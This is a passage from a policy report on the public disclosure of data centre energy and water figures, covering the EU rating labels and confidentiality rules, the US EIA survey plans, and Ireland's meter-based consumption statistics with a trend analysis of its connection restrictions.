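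The objection to deciding every case in advance seems strong. Article 5(5) treats a site's water use in the previous year the same as the number of servers in its halls, though the two differ greatly in commercial sensitivity. It is less clear how much an authority would have to release if it considered each request separately. Electricity and water use are environmental information, but they may not count as emissions, since most emissions from a data centre's electricity occur at power stations elsewhere. Exhaust from the site's own generators more clearly counts as emissions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can declare the clause invalid.

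On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking the Commission to delete a clause they called Microsoft's amendment. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the signatories included Alexandra Geese from Germany and Lynn Boylan from Ireland. The Commission was revising the regulation to introduce the rating scheme and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact. The signatories wanted it removed before the revision was final, arguing that the Commission had not balanced commercial confidentiality against the public interest, as the law requires.

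The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official added that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and had adopted a text that reflected them. This only partly answers the journalists, because the first draft kept site figures out of the public database but had no clause aimed at requests for information. Microsoft said that it supports greater transparency and is taking steps towards it "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not respond.

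Sources close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner a more practical reason for the secrecy. They said operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Reporting is a legal duty, so this worry implies that member states don't enforce it well. The worry may be justified, but compliance has been poor even with secrecy. About 35% of the EU's estimated data centres reported in the first round, with the clause in force. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) cites a Commission official who said that only half of some 770 sites required to report had done so in 2026. These figures don't show how many would have reported without the clause. The Netherlands publishes more than other member states, so its reporting rate over the next few rounds could help answer that question.

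### The operator's own duty to publish

The Energy Efficiency Directive separately requires operators to publish information about their own sites. According to a guide by the industry association EUDCA, this includes the owner, the operator, the municipality, data traffic and the performance indicators. The guide contrasts this duty with the regulation's confidentiality rule and concludes that what becomes public about a site depends on how each member state has written the directive into national law.

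The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different parties. Article 5(5) binds the Commission and the member states. It doesn't forbid operators to publish their own figures, and the regulation's introductory recitals state that operators should make the required information public for every site. A company can therefore publish a site's PUE on its website while the ministry that received the same figure must refuse to disclose it.

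If operators decide which figures fall under the directive's trade secret exception, and nobody reviews their decisions, they will mostly publish figures they are happy to show. A researcher who collected PUEs from company websites would have names and exact values, but efficient sites would probably be overrepresented. Missing reports bias the EU averages in the same way, but because the website figures carry names, the researcher can at least list the sites that published nothing and compare their size, age and location with those that did.

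Voluntary publication also weakens the protection of the other operators in a small group. In the three-site example, the large operator's PUE stayed uncertain only because the other two had not published theirs, and it could not have stopped them from doing so.

### What the new labels reveal

The *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) sets out the rules for the public labels. The European Commission adopted it on 21 September, but it could take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected. Their scrutiny period would normally have ended in late November, but it is unclear whether either objected or asked for more time.

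The label grades a site from A to G on PUE and on water usage effectiveness. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, the adopted version gives a site an A for a PUE of 1.15 or lower and a G for a PUE above 1.9. For water, an A requires 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or less, and a G means more than 1.0. The bands in between come from the March draft, published as the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026). Linklaters reports that the July draft left them unchanged.

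| Grade | PUE | Water (litres per kWh of IT energy) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| C | 1.25 to 1.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| D | 1.35 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| E | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| F | 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

Microsoft lobbied for more generous water bands. In a July filing in Germany's lobbying register, it argued that climate, cooling technology and geography affect the ratio, and it proposed a scale with the best grade below 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour and the worst above 2.0. A site that uses 0.25 would have received an A on that scale but will receive a C on the official one. The Commission accepted that climate matters, but it deals with this in an explanatory document that accompanies the label, which also covers the site's size and age, water stress, and the trade-off between saving electricity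 and saving water.

The adopted label also gives the site's location and size category, whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. The March draft listed the site's name, operator and opening date as well. It gave a larger statistical region instead of the municipality used in the reports, but this does little to hide a building named on the same label.

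The March draft's explanatory memorandum, the European Commission's *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), describes the change to the confidentiality clause as an amendment to allow publication of the labels. It also states that the label respects trade secrets and stays close to what Annex IV already makes public. Most of what operators report is missing from the label:

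| Subject | On the label | Reported, but not on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | PUE grade | Total energy, IT energy, exact PUE |
| Water | Grade | Litres used, exact ratio |
| Size | Category | Installed IT power, floor area |
| Heat | Ready for reuse or not | Heat actually reused, its temperature |
| Grid | Offers flexibility or not | Battery capacity offered |
| Computing | Nothing | Server and storage capacity |

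A resident who wants to know how much water a site uses can get only a rough upper limit from the label. The "large" category ends at 10 MW of installed IT power. A 10 MW site running its equipment at full power all year would use 87.6 GWh of IT energy and, with a B for water, at most 17.5 million litres. The true figure could be a tenth of that. The "very large" category, which covers the sites neighbours worry about most, has no upper end, so the label gives no limit for them.

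Labels are more useful for tracking a site over time. If they carry names, a researcher can save them each year and follow hundreds of identified sites, which the published averages don't allow. But the grades are coarse, so an operator that improves its PUE from 1.69 to 1.51 stays at E, while one that goes from 1.36 to 1.35 moves up from D to C. Operators just above a boundary have the most to gain from a small improvement or a favourable measurement, so an evaluator should be suspicious if many sites are just inside a grade. Checking for this would require the exact figures, which only the authorities have.

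Some of the grade boundaries match minimum standards on which the Commission is consulting. Under the thresholds IO+ reports, existing data centres would need a PUE below 1.5 and a water ratio of no more than 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour by 2030. Energy grades E to G cover sites above 1.5, and water grades D to G cover sites above 0.4, so anyone could see from the label which operators had reported figures over the limit. New sites would need a PUE of 1.3 by design and 1.4 within three years of operation. Because 1.3 falls in the middle of grade C and 1.4 in the middle of grade D, the label would not show whether a site with either grade complied, and an inspector would need the confidential figures. For any of the limits, the inspector would also have to verify that the operator had measured correctly.

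Energy sources are the part of the label readers could most easily misinterpret. The rules allow a site to match its yearly consumption with certificates for renewable power, whenever that power was generated. A data centre that uses 100 GWh a year, half of it at night from gas plants, can buy certificates for 100 GWh of solar power and count as fully renewable. The March draft would have required certificates to match consumption in each 15-minute period, where such certificates were available, and to come from the same electricity price zone. Linklaters notes that the July draft dropped the time matching from the basic indicator and accepted certificates from connected zones. The July draft moved the stricter test to a separate indicator for power from new plants. IO+ warns that the same loophole could weaken the planned standard of 100% renewable energy. Checking a site's renewable claim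 properly would require consumption data for each interval, which operators don't report to the database.

The labels will also make it easier to work out the exact figures behind the averages, if the Commission continues to publish both. In the three-site example, the large site would have an A, the medium one a D and the small one an E. Outsiders would then know that the medium site's PUE was between 1.35 and 1.5 and the small site's between 1.5 and 1.7, instead of having to assume that both were between 1.1 and 2.0. Combined with the average of 1.182, these ranges mean that the large site's PUE is at least 1.147, and its A grade means that it is at most 1.15. If the average is rounded to 1.18, the range is still only 1.14 to 1.15. The Commission could avoid this by giving averages for small groups as grades too.

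## The United States: building a national survey of data centre energy use

The United States has no counterpart to the EU database. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency within the US Department of Energy, has the job of building one. Its first attempt covered only cryptocurrency miners and ended within weeks after a legal challenge.

### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

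Cryptocurrency mines are data centres whose machines repeat one kind of calculation to earn digital coins. In January 2024 the EIA ordered 82 miners to report on their sites. According to the Uptime Institute, the EIA wanted facility details, energy consumption and demand, and a count of installed equipment.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. It normally has to invite public comments for 60 days, and then for another 30 when it submits its survey form to OMB. The EIA skipped both periods by asking for emergency clearance, arguing that a rise in the price of bitcoin could increase mining and strain the grid in cold weather.

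The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February. Kearney, who covered the EIA's later plans for Reuters, reports that they called the survey rushed and invasive. A federal judge in Texas suspended it almost at once, finding that the EIA probably could not justify an emergency. The agency settled in March. It dropped the survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had received, and promised to seek public comment before trying again.

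The case was about procedure, and the EIA lost all the data because it tried to save a few months. A 1974 law requires businesses that are major energy consumers to give the EIA the data it needs, so the agency could probably have compelled the same answers if it had waited.

The EIA nevertheless used emergency clearance again in February 2026, for a mandatory form for state air pollution offices to report which companies had permits for backup generators. OMB approved it in a day, without public comment, but only for six months, so the EIA had to start the ordinary process a few weeks later. The attorneys general of ten states and the District of Columbia objected in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). They mainly argued that the 1974 law applies to those who own or operate facilities, not to states, and that the EIA could ask the generators' owners directly. A data centre operator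 could not rely on that argument, since the law clearly covers its business.

### The 2026 pilots

The EIA took a slower route for data centres, launching three pilot studies on 25 March 2026 (EIA, 2026). It used web forms in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It ran the pilots under a standing clearance for testing questionnaires, which let it start quickly but meant that answers had to be voluntary. The agency identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data centre in the region. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

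In an April letter to two senators, the EIA (2026) said it was asking about PUE, floor area, year of construction and behind-the-meter generation, but that each site would get only some of the questions, depending on its location. The survey may therefore collect data on cooling in Texas, for example, but not in Virginia.

The 196 companies run 1,066 data centres in the three regions, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If each company reported on one site, the EIA would have data on 18% of those data centres. WIRED's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* reports that the companies could also choose which site to report on.

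Suppose every company has five sites with equal IT loads, a new one with a PUE of 1.2 and four old ones with a PUE of 1.5. The true average is 1.44. If every company reports its new site, the pilot's average is 1.20, which is 0.24 too low. Getting more companies to answer would not reduce this error, even if all 196 took part. If the EIA picked one site from each company at random, the result would be close to 1.44.

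This bias is hard to correct because companies may choose sites for different reasons. A company that wants to look efficient, or to finish the form quickly, will probably pick a new building with good meters. One that worries about its data leaking might pick a small old site and keep its AI campus out of the survey, which would make PUE look worse and consumption look lower. If the chosen sites used 30 GWh a year on average and all sites averaged 60, multiplying the pilot average by 1,066 would give 32 TWh instead of 64. A company could also choose a different site the next year, so the average might change even if no building did.

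This matters less if the EIA uses the pilots only to test its questions, which was their main purpose. But if companies pick their best-metered sites, the agency won't learn which questions they can't answer for older buildings. The EIA could have asked each company for the electricity use of all its sites, then picked one site at random for the detailed questions.

Many companies may not have answered. In an earlier voluntary pilot, which asked utilities about disconnecting customers, the agency received 201 complete answers and 16 partial ones, while 30 utilities refused and 415 never replied, according to EIA's *Supporting Statement for Generic Clearance for Questionnaire Testing and Research* (2025). At the same rate of complete answers (roughly 30%), the data centre pilots would have produced reports on about 60 sites, less than 6% of the 1,066.

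The actual response rate is unknown. The EIA had asked for the first answers by May and planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states. By late November it did not appear to have published any results, and it is unclear whether the second round took place.

In its letter, the EIA set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for finishing both rounds of pilot surveys, after which it would develop the mandatory survey. Particle.news' *EIA Plans Mandatory Nationwide Survey of Data Center Energy Use* instead reported that the mandatory survey would be in place by that date. The mistake is understandable, because *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, described a mandatory survey "following completion of its pilot surveys no later than September 30, 2026".

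### The proposed national survey

The EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment. The agency expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend about nine hours each on the form. It plans to run the first survey in 2027, to collect data for 2026, and to publish national statistics on energy use and electricity demand.

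The public can comment until 26 January 2027. A 30-day comment period at OMB follows, so the EIA can't send out the form before late February.

The notice leaves open whether companies will have to answer, though the EIA told the senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey. A voluntary survey would let companies leave out sites they would rather not discuss, bringing back the bias from the pilots, in which companies chose which building to report. A mandatory survey of every site above 1 MW would remove that choice.

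It is also unclear what counts as one site. The survey's definition of a data centre includes a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). If a campus of six equal buildings, each with a PUE of 1.5, files a single report, and better cooling lowers one building's PUE to 1.2, the campus figure falls only to 1.45, and an evaluator could easily miss the improvement.

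### Answers for statistical use only

The EIA proposes to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress first passed in 2002 and renewed in 2018. An agency that collects data under this law promises respondents that it will use their answers only for statistical purposes, meaning to describe or analyse groups. Without the respondent's consent, nobody may use an identifiable answer to regulate, investigate or penalise the company that gave it. The public can't obtain identifiable answers through a freedom of information request, and an official who knowingly discloses one faces up to five years in prison.

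Suppose a state limits PUE to 1.3 and a data centre there reports 1.6 to the EIA. The EIA is not allowed to tell the state, so state inspectors would have to collect the figure again under their own powers. In the EU, a ministry would already have the figure under the operator's name. The EIA could fine a company for refusing to answer a mandatory survey, but not for reporting a PUE above the state's limit.

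The arrangement works much better for evaluation. The EIA knows which site each answer belongs to, so it can query a strange figure and follow the same building from year to year. It could compare sites in the state that limits PUE with similar sites elsewhere, and publish the difference. Operators also have less reason to make their figures look better than they are if no regulator will see them. Outside researchers might be able to do the same work. In February 2026 the EIA sought approval for security requirements that researchers must meet to use its confidential data (EIA, 2026).

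The EIA can also offer a weaker promise, to withhold an answer from the public only if it is exempt from freedom of information law, for example as a trade secret. Anyone refused the figure can challenge the decision in court, and other federal agencies can obtain company data for official purposes, including regulation. The clearance for the pilots allowed either promise. The EIA did not specify in its announcement or its letter to the senators which one it gave to data centre operators.

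The EIA does not make the stricter promise in every survey, and did so in only 11 in 2018, according to its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019). By proposing it for data centres, the agency has chosen to put operators' cooperation ahead of regulators' use of the data.

### Who should see the figures

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had asked for more public disclosure. In a letter published by Warren's office (2026), they urged the EIA to require yearly reports and release the information to the public. They wanted the reports to cover hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices data centres pay, their deposits, and the cost of grid upgrades and who pays it. They did not specify whether the public should see figures for each site. Maksimov would also require separate figures for computing equipment, cooling, power delivery, AI training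 and AI use.

Operators object that site figures reveal their tenants, costs and expansion plans. The EIA has long published certain figures for individual natural gas processing plants, so the US energy industry is already used to some disclosure of this kind. The agency also once surveyed independent power producers online about publishing state price data that it had been withholding to protect companies, and all 19 respondents expected no effect on their business. The survey is weak evidence about data centres, because a state average reveals less than a site's figures and a power plant has no tenants to protect. But it suggests that an agency should ask companies what harm they expect before assuming that every figure is sensitive.

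How much should be published depends on what the figures are for. Grid forecasters mostly need good averages. Much of their difficulty comes from projects that may never be built. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, as saying that speculation by developers had led to overstated connection queues across the country. A survey of operating sites can't identify those projects, but it could show how much of their design capacity data centres actually use. If sites of a certain type peak at 60% of capacity, a utility with credible requests for 1,000 MW could plan for about 600 MW. Forecasters can use that percentage without knowing which sites it came from, but calculating it requires data on peak demand, and the EIA's letter mentioned only annual consumption.

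Grid planners need names and locations, but they can get them through utilities without publication. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, has approved a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more on the PJM grid in the eastern United States. Texas has its own state law on large loads.

Regulators need more than a national average to protect other customers from higher bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation for one data centre and recovers only $40 million from that data centre. Other customers may have to pay the remaining $60 million. The evidence is in the contract between the utility and the data centre, but such contracts are often confidential, according to Senator Warren's office's *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026). A state regulator needs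 to see that contract with the customer's name on it. Consumer groups have a good case for seeing the cost figures too, since they can't otherwise contest the utility's rates, but they don't need to know how many servers the customer owns.

In October, the Department of Energy made a similar argument for tracking individual projects. It said that knowing whether a project opens, shrinks or is cancelled can help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

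Such records would become more important under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Congress passed on 1 December, according to 商傳媒. The bill would make utilities charge data centres more for transmission and pass the money on to other customers. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centres could pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than under current policy. To collect this money, a utility must identify which of its customers are data centres, and it can't get their names from the EIA's confidential survey.

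The bill would also require the EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, which utilities already use to report their electricity sales, revenue and customer numbers. If utilities had to report data centres separately, anyone could divide revenue by sales to find the average price that a utility's data centres pay. This average would help to show whether the new charges were working, and it would not identify individual sites unless the utility served only one or two.

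The senators' case for named data is strongest for checking companies' promises. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their demand, to pay for grid upgrades and to make backup generators available when power is scarce. A combined total can't show whether each company has kept its promises. If the seven together added 60 TWh of demand and 60 TWh of generation, the pledge would appear fulfilled even if one company had built 20 TWh too much and another had built none of the 20 TWh it needed.

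Checking this would require figures for each company's new demand and new generation in each grid region, because a solar farm in Texas does little to supply a data centre in Virginia. It would not usually require figures for every building, so the operators' objections are weaker here. The EIA could not publish these figures from its survey on its own initiative, but CIPSEA allows disclosure with the respondent's consent, which all seven companies could give.

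## Ireland: totals taken from the grid company's meters

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) calculates national data centre electricity use from meters that the network company already reads, and publishes only totals. Unlike companies in the US pilots, operators cannot refuse to answer or choose which site to report, because the CSO does not ask them for any information.

### Finding data centres among 2.6 million meters

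ESB Networks, which runs the local electricity network, gives the CSO the quarterly consumption of every customer connected to the mains. The file doesn't mark which customers are data centres, so the CSO has to find them. The notes to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025* describe the search:

1. Statisticians check what business each "Large Energy User" is in. This is the network company's category for its biggest customers, and it includes the largest data centres.
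2. They search for the names and aliases of known data centres that use more than 0.5 GWh a year.
3. They look through customers in certain business parks, with the same cut-off.
4. They examine every meter that records more than 1 GWh a year.
5. They fill gaps from the CSO's business register, other organisations' reports and internet searches.

Data centres have no agreed definition, so the CSO looks for meters whose high consumption isn't explained by a large workforce or something else, such as a cement works. If a technology company has both offices and a data centre, the CSO tries to count only the data centre's meters.

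A site that uses 0.5 GWh a year draws 57 kW on average, so the search can find sites well below the EU's 500 kW reporting threshold. It leaves out server rooms that share a meter with a hospital or an office block, because the meter mainly serves something else. It can also miss a new data centre until its consumption passes the cut-off.

The CSO revises earlier years when it finds a meter it had missed or wrongly included. So far the changes have been tiny. The newest release raises each quarter of 2024 by only 1 or 2 GWh from the figures in the CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025). This suggests that the list of sites is stable, but it may still be incomplete, because a data centre that nobody recognises never causes a revision.

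The CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024 SIMS Report* (2025), which describes its methods, states that some readings are estimates and that the network company's file doesn't show which. This probably matters little for the largest sites, whose meters record consumption every 15 minutes. The CSO compares its results with the energy regulator's reports and the national energy balance.

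Ireland's Statistics Act of 1993 lets the CSO use the readings only for statistics and forbids it to pass identifiable details to any other public body. The CSO knows each site's consumption but therefore publishes only a national total each quarter. A few data centres account for most of that total, so a county figure could easily expose one of them. The national figure is safer. If the two largest operators used 2,000 and 1,500 GWh of the 7,663 GWh total, the second could subtract its own use and learn only that the first used at most 6,163 GWh, which is 4,163 GWh above the true figure.

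### The series from 2015 to 2025

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All metered use (GWh) | Data centres' share | Data centres' growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 24,600 | 5% | |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 25,356 | 6% | 20% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 25,725 | 7% | 19% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 26,730 | 8% | 24% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 26,505 | 9% | 14% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 27,056 | 11% | 22% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 28,506 | 14% | 32% |
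| 2022 | 5,273 | 29,824 | 18% | 31% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 30,581 | 21% | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 31,903 | 22% | 10% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 32,986 | 23% | 10% |

Data centres account for about three quarters of the growth in Ireland's metered electricity use since 2015. In the last three months of 2025 they used 1,991 GWh, an average of about 900 MW.

### What the regulator wanted

The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, restricted new data centre connections on 23 November 2021. It acted on advice about network constraints and security of supply from EirGrid, which operates the high-voltage grid, according to a ministerial answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). EirGrid and ESB Networks had to consider factors including whether an applicant was in a constrained part of the grid, which in practice mainly meant the Dublin area. The CRU aimed to allow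 connections only "within the system stability and reliability needs of the electricity network" (quoted in AmCham, *New measures for data centre grid connection applications*, 2021).

The regulator rejected a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry argues in its briefing *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were strict enough to amount to one.

On 12 December 2025, a new policy replaced the 2021 direction for new applications, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The CRU says the policy's objective is "to provide a pathway for data centres to connect to the electricity system", taking account of grid constraints, security of supply and renewable energy targets. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power it can draw from the grid. Within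 six years, it must also match at least 80% of its annual demand with output from additional renewable projects in Ireland.

The CSO publishes the sector's total consumption, which neither measure aims to reduce. The 2021 restrictions were about where and when the grid could cope. A yearly total can still help a little, because data centres run day and night, so their average load is a fair guide to what they add to a winter peak. That average rose from about 480 MW in the last quarter of 2021 to 900 MW four years later. The restrictions clearly didn't stop growth, but it is harder to tell whether they slowed it.

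### Comparing the trend before and after

An interrupted time series is a way of estimating the effect of a change from figures before and after it. The analyst fits a trend to the earlier figures and extends it past the date of the change. The extended trend serves as the counterfactual. In its usual form the model is

consumption = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the change

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The old trend is b, any sudden jump is c, and d is the change in slope. Restricting new connections doesn't disconnect anyone, so c should be close to zero and any effect should appear gradually, as a negative d.

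The result depends heavily on the shape of the old trend. From 2015 to 2021, consumption rose by an average of 462 GWh a year, or 21.6% a year. Either can be extended from the 2021 figure:

| Year | Actual (GWh) | If it had kept rising by 462 GWh a year | If it had kept growing by 21.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,273 | 4,474 | 4,879 |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 4,936 | 5,934 |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 5,398 | 7,217 |
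| 2025 | 7,663 | 5,860 | 8,776 |

Data centres used about 1,800 GWh more in 2025 than the old trend implied under the first method, and about 1,100 GWh less than it implied under the second. Percentage growth fits the early years better, since the yearly increase rose from 242 GWh in 2016 to 982 GWh in 2021. But growth of 21.6% a year could not have lasted, because by 2032 data centres would have used more than the 32,986 GWh that all of Ireland's customers used in 2025. Some slowdown was therefore likely even without the restrictions.

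The start date matters as much. Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry body, told the regulator that grid applications had been frozen since early 2020. If so, the trend should end in 2019. Growth until then averaged 19.0% a year, and at that rate consumption would have reached about 7,090 GWh in 2025. Actual consumption was nearly 600 GWh higher, so using the earlier date turns the apparent saving into an increase.

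### Contracts, half-empty halls and projects that move

Contracts signed before 2021 also delay any effect. Suppose one 50 MW data centre connects each year and takes five years to fill, adding 10 MW a year. Five sites are filling at any time, so the sector's load grows by 50 MW a year. If the last site connects in 2021, growth falls to 40 MW in 2022, 30 MW in 2023 and zero in 2026. If older contracts allow sites to keep connecting through 2024, growth doesn't slow until 2025.

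Ireland has a large backlog of contracted demand, which EirGrid forecast would raise data centre consumption from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, according to the CRU. The CSO's figure for 2025 is only 7.7 TWh, perhaps because sites filled more slowly than EirGrid expected or because the two define data centres differently. The slowdown in 2024 and 2025 is about what we would expect if the restrictions worked with a delay. Peter Lantry, who runs the data centre company Equinix in Ireland, told The Irish Times in *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025) that demand for space was outstripping supply and some sites were nearly full. This gives the explanation some support, but Lantry's company wants more connections, and the CSO's total can't show whether full buildings caused the slowdown.

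The CSO could make the test much better without naming anyone. *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* (Fox, 2023) attributed that year's growth to both existing and new sites, but the published series doesn't separate them. Every meter has a reference number that can serve as a stable pseudonym, so the CSO could publish one total for sites connected before 2022 and another for later ones, provided each group had enough sites. If the older group accounted for nearly all the growth since 2021, that would suggest contracts and half-empty halls had hidden the effect of the restrictions. The CSO would have to link each site's meters carefully, since an existing data centre sometimes gets an additional one.

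A national total also can't show where projects went. If the restrictions moved a 100 MW project from Dublin to a part of Ireland with spare grid capacity, they did what the regulator wanted, but the total would be the same. If the project went to Frankfurt, the Irish total would be lower even though the data centre used the same amount of electricity. Other Irish customers can't show how much electricity data centres would have used without the restrictions, because those customers' consumption was almost flat before and after 2021. Similar data centres elsewhere would be a better comparison group.

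The series also omits demand from data centres that never got a grid connection. The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025) reports that the network companies had identified potential demand for about 5.8 GW beyond existing contracts. Many of the projects behind that figure may never be built, but the restrictions seem to have held back at least some of them.

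It is too early to test the December 2025 policy. The newest figures end that month, and a site that applied under the new rules would need years to build and fill.

### Gas burned behind the meter

Some of the growth may have moved from the electricity grid to the gas grid. If a data centre uses 100 GWh a year and starts generating 20 GWh from gas on site, its electricity meter will record 80 GWh. The CSO's total will fall by 20 GWh, although the servers use as much energy as before. The change might increase emissions, because small on-site generators are less efficient than large power stations, as Daly (2024) pointed out in *Data centres and the carbon budgets*, a report for Friends of the Earth.

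Data centre operators asked for gas connections because they could not get electricity ones, and the number of requests rose every year from 2019 to 2021, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centre demands for gas connections 'could damage Ireland's emissions targets'*. The *Network Development Plan 2024* (2025) from Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned gas network company, confirms that some data centres added gas engines because the grid alone could not meet their new demand. Others use gas only as a backup.

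Answers to parliamentary questions and a newspaper report give the number of gas connections:

| Date | With a contract | Connected | Waiting without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 11 sites, 2,100 MW | not given | 19 sites, 8,104 MW |
| February 2024 | 11 sites, 2,100 MW | 5 sites, 1,379 MW | 20 sites, 8,787 MW |
| June 2025 | 11 sites, 2,100 MW | 7 sites | 15 sites, about 5,300 MW |

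The November 2023 figures are from the Oireachtas (2023), those for February 2024 are from the Oireachtas' *Data Centres* (2024), and the newest are from The Irish Times. The megawatt figures show the most gas the sites may take in an hour, so they are a poor guide to how much the sites burn. In February 2024, fewer than three of the five connected sites were using any gas. A year later, the gas company told the minister that current demand was "only a fraction" of connected capacity.

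Figures for annual gas use are scarce. The Currency's *Gassed up* gives 477 GWh for the year it was written, rising to 2,608 GWh by 2032. If the engines turn 40% of the gas into electricity, they would generate about 190 GWh in the first year and 1,040 GWh in 2032. The 190 GWh is only 2.5% of what data centres took from the grid in 2025, so gas probably explains little of the slowdown so far. The 2032 figure is close to the 1,100 GWh "saving" from the percentage trend, so an analyst who repeats the test that year without gas data could mistake a switch from grid power to gas for a policy success.

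Nobody had complete data on a site's energy supply. The gas company told the minister in 2023 that it did not know which of its customers also had an electricity connection. Its published demand tables have no separate line for data centres either. But it takes daily meter readings for every customer that uses more than 5.55 GWh of gas a year, so the CSO could search those customers for data centres, as it does with electricity customers.

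The CSO would find it hard to publish the result while so few sites burn gas, because a total for two sites would let each operator work out the other's use. Adding the sites' on-site generation to the electricity total would not protect them if the CSO also kept publishing the metered series, because anyone could subtract the metered figure from the combined one. The CSO would have to wait until more sites used gas, or publish only the combined figure.

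The new connection policy may widen the gap. If a data centre's required generator has its own grid connection nearby, the data centre's meter will still record everything the site uses. If the generator sits behind the data centre's meter, the reading will fall whenever it runs. Where the generator connects could also affect the renewable energy rule. A site that uses 400 GWh needs 320 GWh from new renewable projects, but if it generates 100 GWh of that from gas behind the meter and the grid companies rely on the meter reading, it would need only 240 GWh. To enforce the rule, the grid companies need the site's name and its generator readings.

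The CRU expects the generation requirement to increase gas demand, according to Philip Lee's *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026). In June 2026 the CRU proposed that new customers needing more than 50 MW of gas, apart from power stations that sell into the electricity market, should accept cuts to their supply when gas is scarce. Gas Networks Ireland had 17 pending applications of that size in August 2025, totalling 5,466 MW. If it connected them all without such a rule, gas capacity could be 9% short by 2033 on the kind of winter day that comes once in 50 years. The consultation closed in August 2026, and the CRU had not yet made a decision when the Irish Examiner published *Proposed change to way data centres pay for gas*.

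### How the meters compare with operators' reports

| | Irish meter series | Operators' reports to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every grid-connected site the CSO recognises | 18 of an estimated 123 Irish sites in the first round |
| Who measures | Network company | Operator |
| Frequency | Quarterly | Yearly |
| On-site generation | Missing | Part of total energy |
| IT energy, water and heat | Missing | Reported |
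| Public detail | National total | National totals; averages by size and type |

The meter readings are harder to distort. An operator can't use the wrong unit or leave out a site, and the network company and its customer both have money at stake if a reading is wrong.

But a grid meter can't separate the electricity used by servers from that used for cooling, so the Irish series can't be used to check a PUE limit. If better cooling had cut the sector's PUE from 1.4 to 1.3 in 2025, the total would have been about 550 GWh lower. Consumption grew by 690 GWh that year, so the improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

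The EU's study team lacked a full count of sites, but in Ireland the ministry could use the two sources together to see how much of data centres' energy use the reports cover. It would add up the energy that reporting sites took from the grid and compare it with the CSO's total. For example, if 18 sites reported 3,000 GWh for 2023, they would cover 47% of the 6,339 GWh that data centres used, despite being only 15% of the estimated number of sites. To check a single report, the ministry would have to get that site's readings from ESB Networks, since the CSO can't share them.

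## Germany: testing efficiency limits and waste heat rules

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 set legal limits on PUE and created a national register that collects the IT energy figures Ireland's meters can't supply. But the limits for existing data centres start only in July 2027, and the government wants to loosen them before then.

### The limits and the plan to loosen them

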